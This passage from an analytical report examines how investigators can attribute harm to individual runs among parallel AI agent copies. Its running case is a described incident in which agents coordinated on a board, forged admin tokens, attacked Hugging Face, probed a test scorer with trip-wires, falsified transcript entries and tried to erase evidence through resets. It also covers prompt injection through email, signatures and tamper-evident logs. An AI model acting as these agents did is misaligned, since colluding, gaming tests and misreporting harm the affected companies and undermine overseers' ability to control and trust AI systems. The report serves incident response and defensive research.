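Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. They were all reading the same board, and one agent justified continuing partly because "task impossible, peers doing it". A few persuasive posts could therefore have produced the same rate as a disposition common to every copy. This makes the high rate weaker evidence that almost any copy would attack than it would be if each agent had decided independently.

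### Another model reuses the keys

The July 19 attack on OpenAI's own systems suggests that even naming the model may be too narrow. OpenAI reports that agents from a different unreleased model, with different post-training, found material earlier agents had left in parts of Artifactory's cache that were readable without logging in. The material included an encrypted signing key, the means to decrypt it, and code for forging login tokens. The agents decrypted the key and forged an administrator token, which Artifactory accepted. Because they could make a new token whenever they needed one, they did not need to keep a program running on the server. They then took control of a connected cluster of machines.

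OpenAI says this activity did not contribute to the Hugging Face intrusion, but it clearly shows one group of runs depending on another that had acted days before. A report that named only the run that forged the token would omit the runs that supplied the key and the code, and a report that blamed only the research model would omit the model that used that key and code. The cache was a problem for both because it kept what agents wrote and let later agents read it.

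### A handover between duplicates

The message board let runs pass on unfinished work as well as stolen keys. About ten hours after PHASEONE10841 started the board, a second run with the same task and a much larger budget arrived and asked PHASEONE10841 for its notes. PHASEONE10841 reasoned that the second run "can take over research" and posted them. The second run then used the notes to skip a check that PHASEONE10841 had already made.

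The successor became a leading coordinator. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, with its share falling from about 20% on July 9 to about 5% by July 11. Its influence spread further because the agents it gave work to often passed some of it on. Of 30 randomly sampled runs, 9 had received assignments that traced back to the successor. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%.

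Stopping PHASEONE10841 after the handover would not have stopped its projects. A task record would not have distinguished it from its successor, since both had the same task and their runs overlapped.

It would also be wrong to blame the successor for the attack on Hugging Face, because a run can direct much of a group's work and still have a small part in the group's most harmful act. METR found that the successor was not one of the attack's primary coordinators. It sent some assignments after the attack had begun, mainly hoping that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs the agents had to exploit in the test, and lost interest when nobody found a connection.

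The agents planned for losing members. In one team, agent B maintained a file that the others depended on. When the file disappeared and B stopped responding, agent D announced a countdown, waited for objections and restored the file from its own copy. When an experiment was likely to end the run that took part in it, other agents recruited runs that had little budget left. Terminating a single run is a weak remedy against a group that works this way.

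### Recovering part of the graph

Nian and colleagues propose a formal alternative to naming one agent. When work passes down a single line of delegation, they want investigators to recover the whole chain, from the agent that acted back to the person who started the work. When agents produce an outcome jointly, they replace the chain with a *subgraph*, the part of the interaction graph that produced the outcome.

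An interaction graph for the July agents would have a node for each run and an edge wherever one run's message, file or assignment reached another. It is a coarser version of a provenance graph. Investigators would search it backward from the harmful action and discard the edges that made no difference to it. They might then identify nine runs and fourteen messages instead of a single instance.

One of the agents' projects shows what a chain would miss. The agents wanted to know how ExploitGym scored their answers, but an agent stops running soon after it submits one. Agent 49903 suggested leaving behind a script, or "trip-wire", that would report to the board when the scorer read a certain file. The successor to PHASEONE10841 later took up the idea and assigned other agents to recruit volunteers. Early on July 11 they recruited URI23816B, and at least half a dozen agents helped build its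 trip-wire. After URI23816B submitted its answer, the script revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

Investigators who named only the executor would name URI23816B, which may have stopped running before its script sent the message. A chain could add the recruiter, the successor and 49903. Only a subgraph would include the agents that helped write the script, because they contributed to the chain without being links in it.

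It is hard to decide where the subgraph ends. Nearly every agent on the board read messages from many others, so a broad rule would include almost all of them and be of no use. Nian and colleagues do not test a method for drawing the boundary. In their experiments on recovering lost records, which involved four to six agents, they reconstructed which agent wrote each part of a final text and in what order, but not which agents had communicated.

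### When removing one agent changes nothing

One way to draw the boundary is to include every run without which the harm would not have happened. Lawyers call this "but for" causation, and Hu and colleagues propose a probabilistic version of it, κ. Whether this test works depends on how the runs divided the job.

Suppose three runs together destroy a company's table of orders. Run 12 finds the database password and shares it, run 51 turns off the backups, and run 86 deletes the table. Without run 12, nobody could have logged in. Without run 51, the company could have restored the table from a backup. Without run 86, nobody would have deleted it. Each run therefore has a κ of 1, and "but for" causation correctly identifies all three.

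Now suppose the table never had a backup. Run 12 shares the password as before, but runs 51 and 86 both send a delete command. Run 86's command arrives first and deletes the table. Run 51's arrives two seconds later, when there is nothing left to delete.

| Run | Part in the first case | κ | Part in the second case | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Shares the password | 1 | Shares the password | 1 |
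| 51 | Turns off the backups | 1 | Sends a delete command too late | 0 |
| 86 | Deletes the table | 1 | Deletes the table | 0 |

In the second case, run 86 has a κ of 0 even though the database log shows that its command deleted the table. Without run 86, run 51 would have deleted it two seconds later. Without run 51, the table would still have been deleted. "But for" causation therefore puts all the responsibility on the run that shared the password and none on the two that tried to delete the table.

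Removing runs 51 and 86 together would have saved the table, so as a pair they have a κ of 1. Investigators could test groups as well as individual runs, but eight candidates form 255 possible groups, and the number doubles with each additional run.

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed another solution in the 1980s, called the NESS test (for "necessary element of a sufficient set"). Under this test, an event is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough to cause the harm. The shared password and run 86's command were together enough to delete the table, and neither was enough alone, so runs 12 and 86 both count as causes. Run 51 does not, because the table was already gone when its command arrived. To apply the test, though, investigators need to know which run's command arrived first, so allowing for joint causes can require more detail about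 individual runs than simply asking which one did it.

### Why responders still need particular runs

Responders also need that detail to clean up. On July 20, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts and terminated six pods (groups of containers) that models had created. Shutting down the model would not have deleted those accounts. The keys left in Artifactory's cache are a stronger example, because the agents that used them on July 19 ran on a different model. To find such leftovers, responders have to know what particular runs wrote and where.

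Even shutting down a model requires an inventory of what is running. OpenAI reported that the research model's whole family had been shut down, then found another version still in light use and shut it down on July 29.

The copies also did not all behave the same way. METR describes one agent that noticed another uploading malicious datasets to Hugging Face, recognized the activity as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but declined to do either for ethical reasons, though it continued to use stolen logins. A third wanted to email a dataset's owner from a hijacked account and asked the board for permission. Agent 38148C refused on the grounds that this would be social engineering. 38148C appears to be the same run that had found the Hugging Face logins and first made a server disclose its data.

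These cases disprove the claim that any copy would have done the same, but not the weaker claim that most would have. METR documents only one agent that refused to take part at all, and it did not measure how common refusals were. Fewer than 10% of the 533 agents stayed out of the attack, and some of those may have been busy with other work. Still, a company that wants to train its next model to refuse would learn more from the run that stayed out than from a hundred more runs that joined.

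The best evidence for a shared fault also came from examining individual runs. METR searched all of its transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human to the cheating or the attack. It found between three and six, and none of them alerted anyone. Naming one instance would be pointless for that failure to report, but METR could establish this only because it had the transcripts of nearly every run.

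Investigators can also miss an important individual by looking only at the group. METR first thought that "PHASEONE" on the board meant a phase of a collective project. On its third visit to OpenAI, it learned that the word was an agent's name and usually referred to the successor. METR eventually traced nearly every message it sampled to a particular run, even though the agents had acted together.

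In the 200-run example, an operator could test for a shared fault by relaunching 100 copies with run 86's task, inputs and permissions on a test database. If 95 of them delete the table, the operator should repair whatever the copies share, but if only three do, it should look more closely at what happened in run 86. The operator can set up this test only if it has already identified run 86 and recorded its inputs.

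### The operator's responsibility

For compensation, identifying the run can matter much less. In both versions of the three-run example, the table would have survived if the company had not launched the runs. If κ is calculated for the company instead of for each run, it is 1 in both cases. The same is true when investigators never narrow down a set of eight candidates, if one operator launched all eight. Identifying the run matters more when the candidates belong to different operators, because naming the wrong run could then mean blaming the wrong company.

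Hu and colleagues require shares of responsibility to add up to 1. Any share that nobody can assign to a particular person or company goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for instance through better monitoring or incident response, but did not. Under their test of what a party should have foreseen, an operator also could not escape responsibility by keeping poor records, which are a common reason that nobody can identify the run.

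This is a proposal, not law. The paper also discusses the presumption of fault in the EU's AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025.

Some existing laws apply to the operator or developer regardless of which copy acted. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, stops defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that the system caused the harm or that they could have foreseen it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and holds manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It suits a defect that every copy shares, because the victim has to prove that the product was defective but doesn't have to identify the copy that failed. But it applies only to products that reach the market after December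 9, 2026, and it compensates people, not companies, so it would not have helped Hugging Face.

OpenAI's policy is also moving toward treating coordination as a problem in itself. The company plans to settle in advance who can decide to pause an activity, and it is writing rules on which behavior its staff must escalate. Its examples of such behavior include unauthorized coordination between agents or runs. Under such a rule, the improvised message board that responders found on June 27 would have been reason enough to escalate, even if no one knew which agent had started it.

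## What a valid signature does not prove

If the command that deleted the table carries a signature matching run 86's key, identity-first and provenance-first advocates disagree about how far the signature supports the apparent conclusion that run 86 deleted the table.

Checking a signature is a calculation with three inputs: the message, the signature and the public key. In Ed25519, a widely used scheme, the public key is A = aB, where a is a secret number and B is a fixed point on a curve that everyone uses. To sign a message, the signer's software computes a one-time secret number r. It then publishes R = rB and S = r + ha (modulo a fixed large prime), where h is a hash of R, A and the message. Anyone can check whether

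SB = R + hA

The two sides match because SB = rB + haB. Nobody knows a practical way to find a suitable S without the secret number a, and changing one letter of the message changes h.

A successful check shows that something with the matching private key signed exactly these bytes. This can catch a substituted file. On July 9, agents got Artifactory to store a container image they controlled under the name of a trusted one, although OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran the substitute. A machine that compared the image's digest with a signed value would have rejected it.

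The verification equation does not include the run, the machine, the time or the task. A signer can write them into the message, but then the signature protects only the signer's statement about them.

### Who held the key

A valid signature from run 86's key is weak evidence that run 86 requested it if other runs could use the key. Even if they couldn't copy the key, one of them might have sent its own request to run 86's signing software. To rule this out, the responder needs a record from whatever holds the key, showing which container requested each signature.

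The time of signing can also be uncertain. A run could sign a delete command at 13:30 and leave it in a shared folder, where another run finds it and sends it at 14:03. DPoP's signed message includes a time, but the signer fills it in. The standard therefore lets a server require each message to include an unpredictable value that the server recently supplied, so that nobody can sign the message far in advance.

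OpenAI reports that on June 26, July 13 and July 19, agents obtained administrator tokens that Artifactory accepted as validly signed. Rechecking the signatures would not have exposed the problem. Responders would have had to compare the tokens with a record of the administrators the company had approved.

### Whose key it was

Any program can generate a key pair in well under a second and call it "run 86". The launcher therefore has to record which run holds the key before the run first uses it. If the run wrote the record itself, or if somebody added it after the deletion, another run could have claimed the name.

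This is circular, because a run needs a credential to prove which run it is, but has to prove which run it is to get the credential. Surapani and colleagues call this the bootstrap paradox and resolve it in two steps. The platform first authenticates the running program. The run then receives authority for a particular action only after a check of the user, the policy and the request. The first step depends on a *root of trust*, something verifiers already have reason to trust, such as the launcher's key.

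### The agents' signature scheme

The July agents tried to prevent impersonation without a root of trust. On their message board, anyone could post under any handle. At about 07:00 UTC on July 13, an agent announced that it had accidentally impersonated another agent. It blamed "handle confusion" and said its post had triggered something on "node4". Some handles were easy to confuse, such as APR05 and APR25, which two agents were using that morning. A different agent worried that someone might impersonate others on purpose, because "names can be posted by anyone".

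At 07:33, the agent CDA23 posted an Ed25519 public key under its handle and a signed policy requiring signatures on future "GO" messages. Agents used GO to approve an action, HOLD to pause one and VETO to forbid one, so a message under the wrong name could start or stop other agents' work. CDA23 was coordinating much of that day's effort to hack Artifactory. METR believes CDA23 introduced signatures largely so that agents could prove who was giving these orders.

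Agents signed a message by adding the signature to the end of it. An Ed25519 signature is 86 characters as text, so it fits in a directory name. Readers could check it against the key under the author's handle. Soon after CDA23's signed policy, two more signed messages appeared: a plan that asked some agents to hold, and a question. One agent checked all three signatures. At about 08:00 it posted that they were valid, gave its approval and agreed to hold. Another agent then made its own key pair, which it intended to use only for high-stakes approvals and acknowledgments.

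By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had posted public keys and signed a total of 429 messages. All 19 keys appeared within about two hours and twenty minutes. CDA23 signed 90 messages, the most of any agent, and three agents signed one each. A later group of agents rediscovered the board and signed many more messages, but METR did not investigate them because they were active after July 13.

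The scheme dealt with the problem that had prompted it, agents using the wrong handle by mistake. Such an agent could not produce a valid signature for that handle, so anyone who checked would notice. The signatures also let an investigator establish, without transcripts, that CDA23's 90 signed messages all came from one source, unless somebody else had obtained its key.

The signatures could not show which run that source was. METR notes that no root of trust backed an agent's first claim to a name. If an impostor had posted the first key for CDA23, every later check would have confirmed the impostor's messages as CDA23's. METR never located the run that introduced signing. It was missing from the first set of transcripts, and the investigators had no time to search the larger set. A launch record that included the public key would have let them look up the run.

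Nineteen names had keys, but the number of runs may differ. One run could have posted keys under two names, and several runs could have shared a key. PHASEONE10841 gave its notes to its successor before the agents had signing keys, but a later handover like that could have included a private key. Nobody could then have told the two runs' signatures apart.

Signatures also protect only the readers who check them. One agent wondered whether to verify a message, noted that it seemed to come from an agent called FreshX, and ran the script. It then posted that it had acted "per SIGNED" authorization. FreshX had posted a key and signed ten messages that day, so this message may have been genuine. But the agent apparently never checked the signature, so it would presumably have done the same if the signature had been invalid.

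### The confused deputy

Even if the key is secure and the launcher's record connects the key to run 86, the run may have deleted the table because an outsider told it to.

In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described a similar problem with a compiler. The compiler had permission to write files in a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also tell it where to save debugging information. One user gave it the name of the billing file in that directory, which the user had no permission to change, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the billing records.

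Hardy called the compiler a *confused deputy*, the source of the term for misled agents. If the compiler had signed its changes to the billing file, the signature would have been valid and correctly identified the compiler.

In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one of the emails contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The sub-agent makes the payment with a valid credential. The payment service can verify who is calling, but it can't detect that a stranger's email prompted the payment.

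Protecting an agent is harder than protecting Hardy's compiler would have been. The compiler took the file name from a known part of the user's command, so a programmer could have added a check that the user was allowed to write to that file. An agent can pick up an instruction from anything it reads, and whether it obeys depends on the wording and partly on chance. Authority is also spread across the user, the operator and several agents, so there may be no single program with enough information to detect the problem.

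A responder needs a signer's input lineage to find out whether the signer followed a planted instruction. A system can also use the lineage before the action happens. Surapani and colleagues propose labeling each input with its source and checking whether that source has the authority to request the action. They also suggest that an agent should lose write permission after reading untrusted content, until someone authorizes it again. Either rule could stop the payment in the invoice example. The second would also interrupt a lot of legitimate work, because many useful tasks involve reading something from outside the company and then acting on it.

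Another solution is to give the deputy less authority to misuse. In an *object-capability* design, the user would give the compiler access to a particular output file instead of just its name. A user who couldn't write to the billing file couldn't give the compiler access to it. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that enforces this all the way from the user to the tools.

### What the signer was allowed to do

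A run can also exceed its authority without any outside influence. Run 86's ticket may have covered only copying old orders to a new table, while its credential also allowed it to delete tables. Surapani and colleagues point out that ordinary permissions, such as "email.send", do not specify the task or the recipient. Requiring the caller to prove that it holds a key doesn't add this information.

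Authority can also end before a credential expires. If the employee cancels the migration at 14:00 but the run's token lasts until 14:30, a delete command sent at 14:03 has a valid token but is no longer authorized.

To determine whether the signer had permission, a responder needs a record of what the task allowed at that moment. Surapani and colleagues use the term *authorization envelope* for a document that lists the permitted operations, objects and recipients, the time window, and how far the agent may delegate the work. Run 86's envelope could allow it to read the orders table and write to the archive until 15:00, but not delete anything. A responder could compare the delete command with these limits, and a gateway with the same document could have refused the command.

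A valid signature does not prove that whoever wrote the envelope had the right to grant permission. It could show that CDA23's key had signed an approval for an action against Artifactory, but CDA23 had no right to approve it. Some agents treated the board as an authority anyway. One found credentials for a cloud service and reasoned that it could check what they gave access to, because nothing on the board prohibited using them. Another gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when nobody replied.

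The Human Delegation Provenance protocol, which Surapani and colleagues describe, also uses Ed25519 keys. Unlike the agents' scheme, it starts from a record of what a person authorized, and each delegation adds a signed step to the chain. A system can reject an action that has no valid record of human authorization. But an agent with a valid chain can still follow a planted instruction.

### Whether the signed description is accurate

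A signer can sign a false statement. One of the July agents used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository. It titled the proposal "Draft: CI diagnostics", which sounds like routine testing. Developers often sign code changes, and a signature on this one would have protected the misleading description from later editing without making it more accurate.

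Descriptions can also be wrong by accident. Surapani and colleagues warn that a tool's behavior can drift from its published description. Suppose a tool called "archive table" originally copied a table, but a later version also deletes the original. A run could sign an accurate record of calling the tool, but the record would not include the deletion.

The best evidence of what happened usually comes from the system the action affected. If an agent deletes database rows, for example, the database can log the exact command it ran and the number of rows it removed, and sign that entry with its own key. A responder can then compare the signed request with the signed result. The run's transcript is a weaker check, because agents can put false entries in it.

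### Valid credentials but no task

Every credential behind an action can be valid even when nobody can connect the action to a task. Suppose an employee files a ticket, and a coordinating agent gives part of the work to a sub-agent. The sub-agent calls a service, which sends a delete command to the database. Each of these programs proves its identity to the next. But the coordinating agent describes the work in its own words and leaves out the ticket number, and the company deletes that agent's logs a week later. After that, an investigator can still confirm that each credential was genuine, but not which ticket led to the delete command, or whether any ticket did.

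Surapani and colleagues call this an *authenticated-but-unattributed call*. They distinguish a cryptographic record of who called whom from a record of the task, its limits and the sources behind the request. In the example, only the cryptographic record remains.

They consider such a call more dangerous than an unauthenticated one because it looks legitimate. This is a good argument about prevention, since a database can refuse a call that has no credential. After the damage is done, though, the credential is useful because the responder can revoke it.

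The problem may be common. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the identity software company Strata, in which only 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. An organization that could do this in nine of its ten environments would not count, so the share of actions that nobody can trace may be much lower than 72%.

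To keep the link, each program can include the ticket number in the signed part of its request, so that nobody can change it on the way. The receiving service also has to reject requests that lack a ticket number, because an agent that writes a new request can leave it out. A signed ticket number could still be wrong, so the service should check that the ticket was open and that the agent was working on it.

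### What better protection for keys can fix

Advocates of an identity-first approach can reply that some of these failures come from poor key handling. The July agents generated their own keys and attached them to names that nobody had checked. A company that controls how its agents start can do much better.

| Measure | What it helps to establish | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the key in a security chip or a separate signing program | Nobody copied the key | Another program may get the chip or signing program to sign its request |
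| Attestation before the run receives a certificate | The key belonged to a known program on a known machine before its first use | The program may later read a planted instruction |
| Credentials that expire quickly | A stolen credential was useful only for a short time | Deleting a table may take less than a second |
| A separate key for each run | Which run's key signed the request | The run may have exceeded its task or misdescribed its action |

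With all four measures and a launch record, a responder could be fairly confident that run 86 sent the delete command.

That confidence depends on the agents not controlling the machine. A signing program on the virtual machine that two of the July agents took over would probably have signed whatever they sent it. A security chip would not have prevented this, because whoever controls the machine can still use the chip to sign requests, even if they can't copy the key. Moving the signing program to another machine helps only if the program can still identify which run sent each request. An agent that takes over a virtual machine shared by several runs may be able to make requests in any of their names, so giving each run its own virtual machine is safer.

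Better keys cannot show whether the run followed a planted instruction or whether its signed description was accurate. They can help more with authorization if the credential specifies the limits of the task. Surapani and colleagues describe proposals for tokens that are tied to a particular call and let each agent pass on only part of the authority it received. If run 86's token had covered only copying, the database could have rejected the delete command and prevented the damage. But these proposals are at an early stage, and it is still unclear how to describe a task precisely enough for software to enforce and simply enough for people to understand.

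Strict limits cannot prevent every misuse either. Suppose a company allows its invoice agent to pay up to $500 per invoice, and a fake invoice for $480 arrives by email. The agent runs an attested program, signs the payment with its own key, and stays within its limit. The payment log correctly records which run made the payment, but the company has to examine the email to discover the fraud.

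## Whether logs and behavior can tell copies apart

When a signature can't show why a run acted, responders depend on records of what the run read and did. Those records can contain false entries and gaps. Responders may then try to recognize the run by how it writes or works, but copies of one model tend to write and work alike.

### False entries in transcripts

Some of the July agents falsified parts of their own transcripts. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it reviewed, or about 7%. In the falsified parts, the recorded tool activity did not match what the run had done. In one transcript, a command that should have printed one word is shown printing a different one.

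All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests. It looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none, but it could not rule it out because a skillful attempt might leave no signs. METR thinks the true number of affected transcripts is somewhat higher than 96, since its automated search missed several cases, including one by PHASEONE10841. It doubts that agents did anything much worse, mainly because it would expect to have also seen attempts of intermediate severity.

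The agents were trying to fool the test's automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. In the cases METR saw, no agent mentioned wanting to deceive people. But a false entry misleads an investigator whatever its purpose. The agents showed no interest in falsifying their reasoning, though, and the transcripts recorded their preparations, so a responder who read one from the beginning could learn that its later entries were unreliable, but not what had really happened.

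In the deleted-table example, suppose the responder has narrowed the candidates to eight runs and searches their transcripts for the delete command. If run 86 sent the command but its transcript shows a harmless one, the search misses run 86. If no other transcript contains the command, the responder knows that a record is wrong or missing. It is worse if run 51 also tried to delete the table and failed, because its transcript then contains the only delete command and the responder will probably blame run 51.

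If 7% of transcripts had a false entry and those transcripts were spread at random, there would be a 44% chance that at least one of the eight was affected. Most false entries would be unrelated to the deletion. If agents shared techniques, as the July agents did, the false entries would not be spread at random, and either all or none of a team's runs might have them.

### Gaps after a reset

The container resets erased part of some July agents' memory and the most recent part of their transcripts. Messages the agents had already posted for others remained.

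A gap in a transcript does less harm than a false entry, provided the responder notices the gap. If seven of the eight transcripts are complete and don't contain the delete command, and the eighth has a gap at 14:03, the eighth run probably issued it. If two transcripts have gaps at that time, either run could have issued it. A responder who overlooks the gaps will clear all eight runs and look elsewhere.

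Resets also make an agent's own account of its actions less useful. If a reset erased the deletion from run 86's memory, run 86 could deny it without lying. A surviving message, such as one from run 86 telling other agents that the old table was gone, might fill the gap, but only if the responder can establish who wrote it. The transcript that would normally show this is incomplete because of the reset.

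The responder also can't treat a gap as a sign of guilt, since most resets had innocent causes as far as METR could tell. But some agents tried to trigger resets on purpose to erase evidence that they had seen a test answer. METR saw no attempt succeed by July 13 and thinks success was unlikely, because the agents kept failing despite a lot of effort.

### Logs that expose later edits

An *append-only log* accepts new entries but offers no way to change or delete old ones. An operator can build one by sending each entry to a separate service whose only command is "add", or to storage that blocks overwriting for a fixed period. Someone who takes over the service or the storage may still get around the restriction, so a way to detect changes is also useful.

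A *hash chain* does this by including in each entry the hash of the entry before it, as in Hood's proposal for signed action records. Here is a log with three entries and invented hashes, shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Event | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02, run 86 opens the notes file | None | a41c |
| 2 | 14:03, run 86 deletes the table | a41c | 7be0 |
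| 3 | 14:05, run 51 reports a missing table | 7be0 | d902 |

Each entry's hash covers the event and the previous entry's hash. Suppose somebody changes "run 86" to "run 12" in entry 2. The hash of entry 2 changes to, say, 33f8, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, 7be0, so anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch.

A careful forger would also rewrite entry 3 to contain 33f8. This takes a computer almost no time and makes the chain consistent again, but the hash of entry 3 is then no longer d902. The chain protects the log only if someone has saved the latest hash where the forger can't change it. A saved hash also exposes a forger who deletes entry 3, which would leave a valid chain of two entries. If the operator saves the latest hash once an hour, a forger can still rewrite up to an hour of recent entries without detection.

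METR could not rule out that agents had altered the July message board before OpenAI copied it on July 20. By July 19, agents had gained administrator permissions on the cluster that ran Artifactory. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the messages in any important way, because it saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw them succeed. However, it had no transcripts from July 19 to check. If somebody had kept the board's messages in a hash chain and saved the latest hash on July 13, METR could have confirmed that the messages up to that date were unchanged.

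A hash chain cannot expose an entry that was false when it was written, or reveal an event that nobody recorded. If run 86's software wrongly logs at 14:03 that the run listed some tables, every later check will confirm that nobody has changed the entry. The false entries METR found were false when written, so a hash chain would not have exposed any of them.

### Comparing records from different systems

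A false entry is easier to catch if a system outside the agent's control recorded the same event. For the deleted table, a responder could compare run 86's transcript with the log of the gateway that passes on its requests and with the database's own log:

| Run 86's transcript | Gateway log | Database log | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 86 listed the tables | Run 86 sent a delete command | The table was deleted | The transcript is false |
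| Nothing at 14:03 | Run 86 sent a delete command | The table was deleted | The transcript has a gap |
| Run 86 sent a delete command | Nothing at 14:03 | The table was deleted | Run 86 bypassed the gateway, or the gateway log has a gap |
| Run 86 sent a delete command | Run 86 sent a delete command | No deletion | The command failed, or somebody altered the database log |

With the transcript alone, the responder would clear run 86 in the first case and might do so in the second.

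Agreement between two records is strong evidence only if they can't easily be wrong for the same reason. If each is wrong about one event in 100, independently of the other, both will be wrong about the same event for one event in 10,000. But if the gateway copies its description of each command from the agent's software, a false description will appear in both logs, and the second adds no evidence. The same is true if an agent has taken over both systems.

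Some of the July agents found log files inside their own containers that they could edit or delete. They concluded, correctly in METR's view, that these files were not the authoritative record.

An outside record can also show that something needs investigating. On July 28, 2026, the security team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a test of several models. The team could see this traffic without any report from the agents. AISI had run the same cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and it found that agents in 10 of those runs had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations on the internet. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

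### Finding the mistake in a log

Even an accurate log may contain thousands of steps, so researchers have tested whether models can find the one that caused a failure, a task they call *failure attribution*. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the benchmark on which Liu and colleagues also tested their method. Its logs come from 127 systems and cover 184 cases, 126 from automatically generated teams and 58 from teams designed by hand. A model has to identify both the agent responsible and the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed.

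*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) appears to report the highest scores so far. Its method maps which steps used the results of earlier ones. It then picks out suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and what it affected, and uses a model to choose the decisive step. In one case, the agent WebSurfer retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent, Assistant, overlooked a film in it at step 16, and step 19 gave the wrong total. The method identified step 16 as the decisive step, which matches the benchmark's label.

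Liu and colleagues list the scores for random guessing separately for the two groups of cases. Weighted by the number of cases in each, they come to about 24% for the agent and 14% for the step:

| Task | Random guess | Best method of Zhang and colleagues | Best result of Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the responsible agent | 24% | 53.5% | 72.3% |
| Name the exact step | 14% | 14.2% | 52.7% |

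In 2025, the best method found the right step about as often as guessing would. Newer models alone don't explain the improvement. Deng and colleagues gave GLM-5.2, the model behind their best result, a whole log and asked directly for the answer. It identified the right step only 17.9% of the time, and the right agent 62.5% of the time.

These scores are less relevant to parallel copies than they look, because the logs already name the agent that took each step. Deng and colleagues' method finds the step and then reads the name. The agents also tend to have different jobs, and there are few of them. Of the 121 automatically generated cases that *POIROT* (2026) uses, 89 have three agents and none has more than four. If three agents are equally likely and the wrong answers are split evenly between the other two, an answer that is right 72.3% of the time reduces the uncertainty only from 1.6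 bits to about 1.1.

A much larger successor, Who&When Pro, contains 12,326 failed runs. Its makers inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). The labels are reliable because the makers know which step they changed. On a selection of 300 text logs, Deng and colleagues found the exact step 80.3% of the time. In the 89 logs from systems with several agents, they named the right agent 85.4% of the time, though with so few logs that figure could be off by about seven percentage points.

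An inserted error may be easier to find than a natural one. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined 311 logs from one of the systems in Who&When Pro. Each log has 30 steps, so a random guess would find the error about 3% of the time. A simple word-based classifier that looked at each step on its own found the error in all 311. In 310 of them, the agent's recorded reasoning also stopped right after the error, a side effect of how the benchmark's makers had inserted it.

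Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1, an older model without that training. When they added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 points, while the two untrained models they tested lost at most nine. Deng and colleagues did not train their models on the labels, so their scores probably depend less on this flaw. Still, their 52.7% on the original benchmark is a better guide to a real incident than the 80.3%, because nobody inserted the errors in the original benchmark's logs.

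Xu and Gao also checked AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes inserted and natural failures. Overall, a word-based classifier and GPT-4.1 each found the first faulty step in 50.3% of cases. The classifier did better on inserted errors (65.7%, against 48.1% for GPT-4.1) but worse on natural ones (20.0%, against 54.5%). A responder who chose a tool by its overall score could not see this difference.

Scoring rules can also reward blaming every agent. Aegis, a benchmark unrelated to the gateway of the same name, tests how well a method identifies the agents at fault in a conversation. Under a rule that gives partial credit, accusing every agent scored 49.2% and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. When Xu and Gao counted only answers that named exactly the right agents, accusing every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%. The stricter rule is the relevant one for a responder who wants to stop one run and leave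 the rest working.

A further successor, TraceElephant, also includes what each agent saw at every step, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). This information is close to the input lineage a responder would want, and TraceElephant could help measure how much such records improve an investigation.

### Marking each agent's text

These methods depend heavily on the agents' names in the logs. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, replaced every agent's name in Who&When logs with "Agent" and asked a small model which agent was responsible. Its accuracy, which had ranged from 35% to 54% across three ways of searching the log, fell to 4% for one and to zero for the other two.

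Implicit Execution Tracing hides a mark in the text itself. Each agent has a secret key. Before the model chooses each token, the agent's software uses the key to make some tokens slightly more likely and others slightly less. A reader shouldn't notice the difference. An auditor who holds all the keys can check which one best matches each stretch of about 64 tokens, and look for where the best match changes from one agent to another.

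Nian and colleagues tested this on conversations among four to six agents that all used the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. From the final text alone, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Two language models that read unmarked text and guessed which agent had written each part got 19% to 32% right. Random guessing would score 17% to 25%.

The method worked less well for identifying the agent at fault. When Nian and colleagues used the marks to restore the missing names in the Who&When logs, the small model named the right agent 21% to 24% of the time. Random guessing scores 29% on the automatically generated cases, which made up most or all of this test.

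Marking could separate parallel copies if each run had its own key, and it would still work after somebody had copied the text into an email and lost the log. But it has several limits:

- Agents have to cooperate. Nian and colleagues did not test agents that remove or forge marks, and anyone who obtains run 86's key could presumably write text that appears to come from run 86.
- Rewriting weakens the mark. Translating the text into French and back cost at most 2.4 percentage points of accuracy, but a round trip through Chinese cost more than five.
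- Short texts contain too little evidence. A command to delete a table may be only a few tokens long.
- The mark identifies who generated the words, not who used them. If run 12 writes a command and run 51 copies and sends it, the mark will point to run 12.

It is also unclear how well the method would work with 200 runs. Accuracy barely changed when Nian and colleagues more than tripled the number of keys the auditor had to consider, but even the larger number was probably far below 200. With more keys, a wrong one is more likely to match a short passage by chance.

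### Why style can't separate identical copies

Writing style can help to identify a model because different models prefer different words and phrases. A responder can express this as a ratio:

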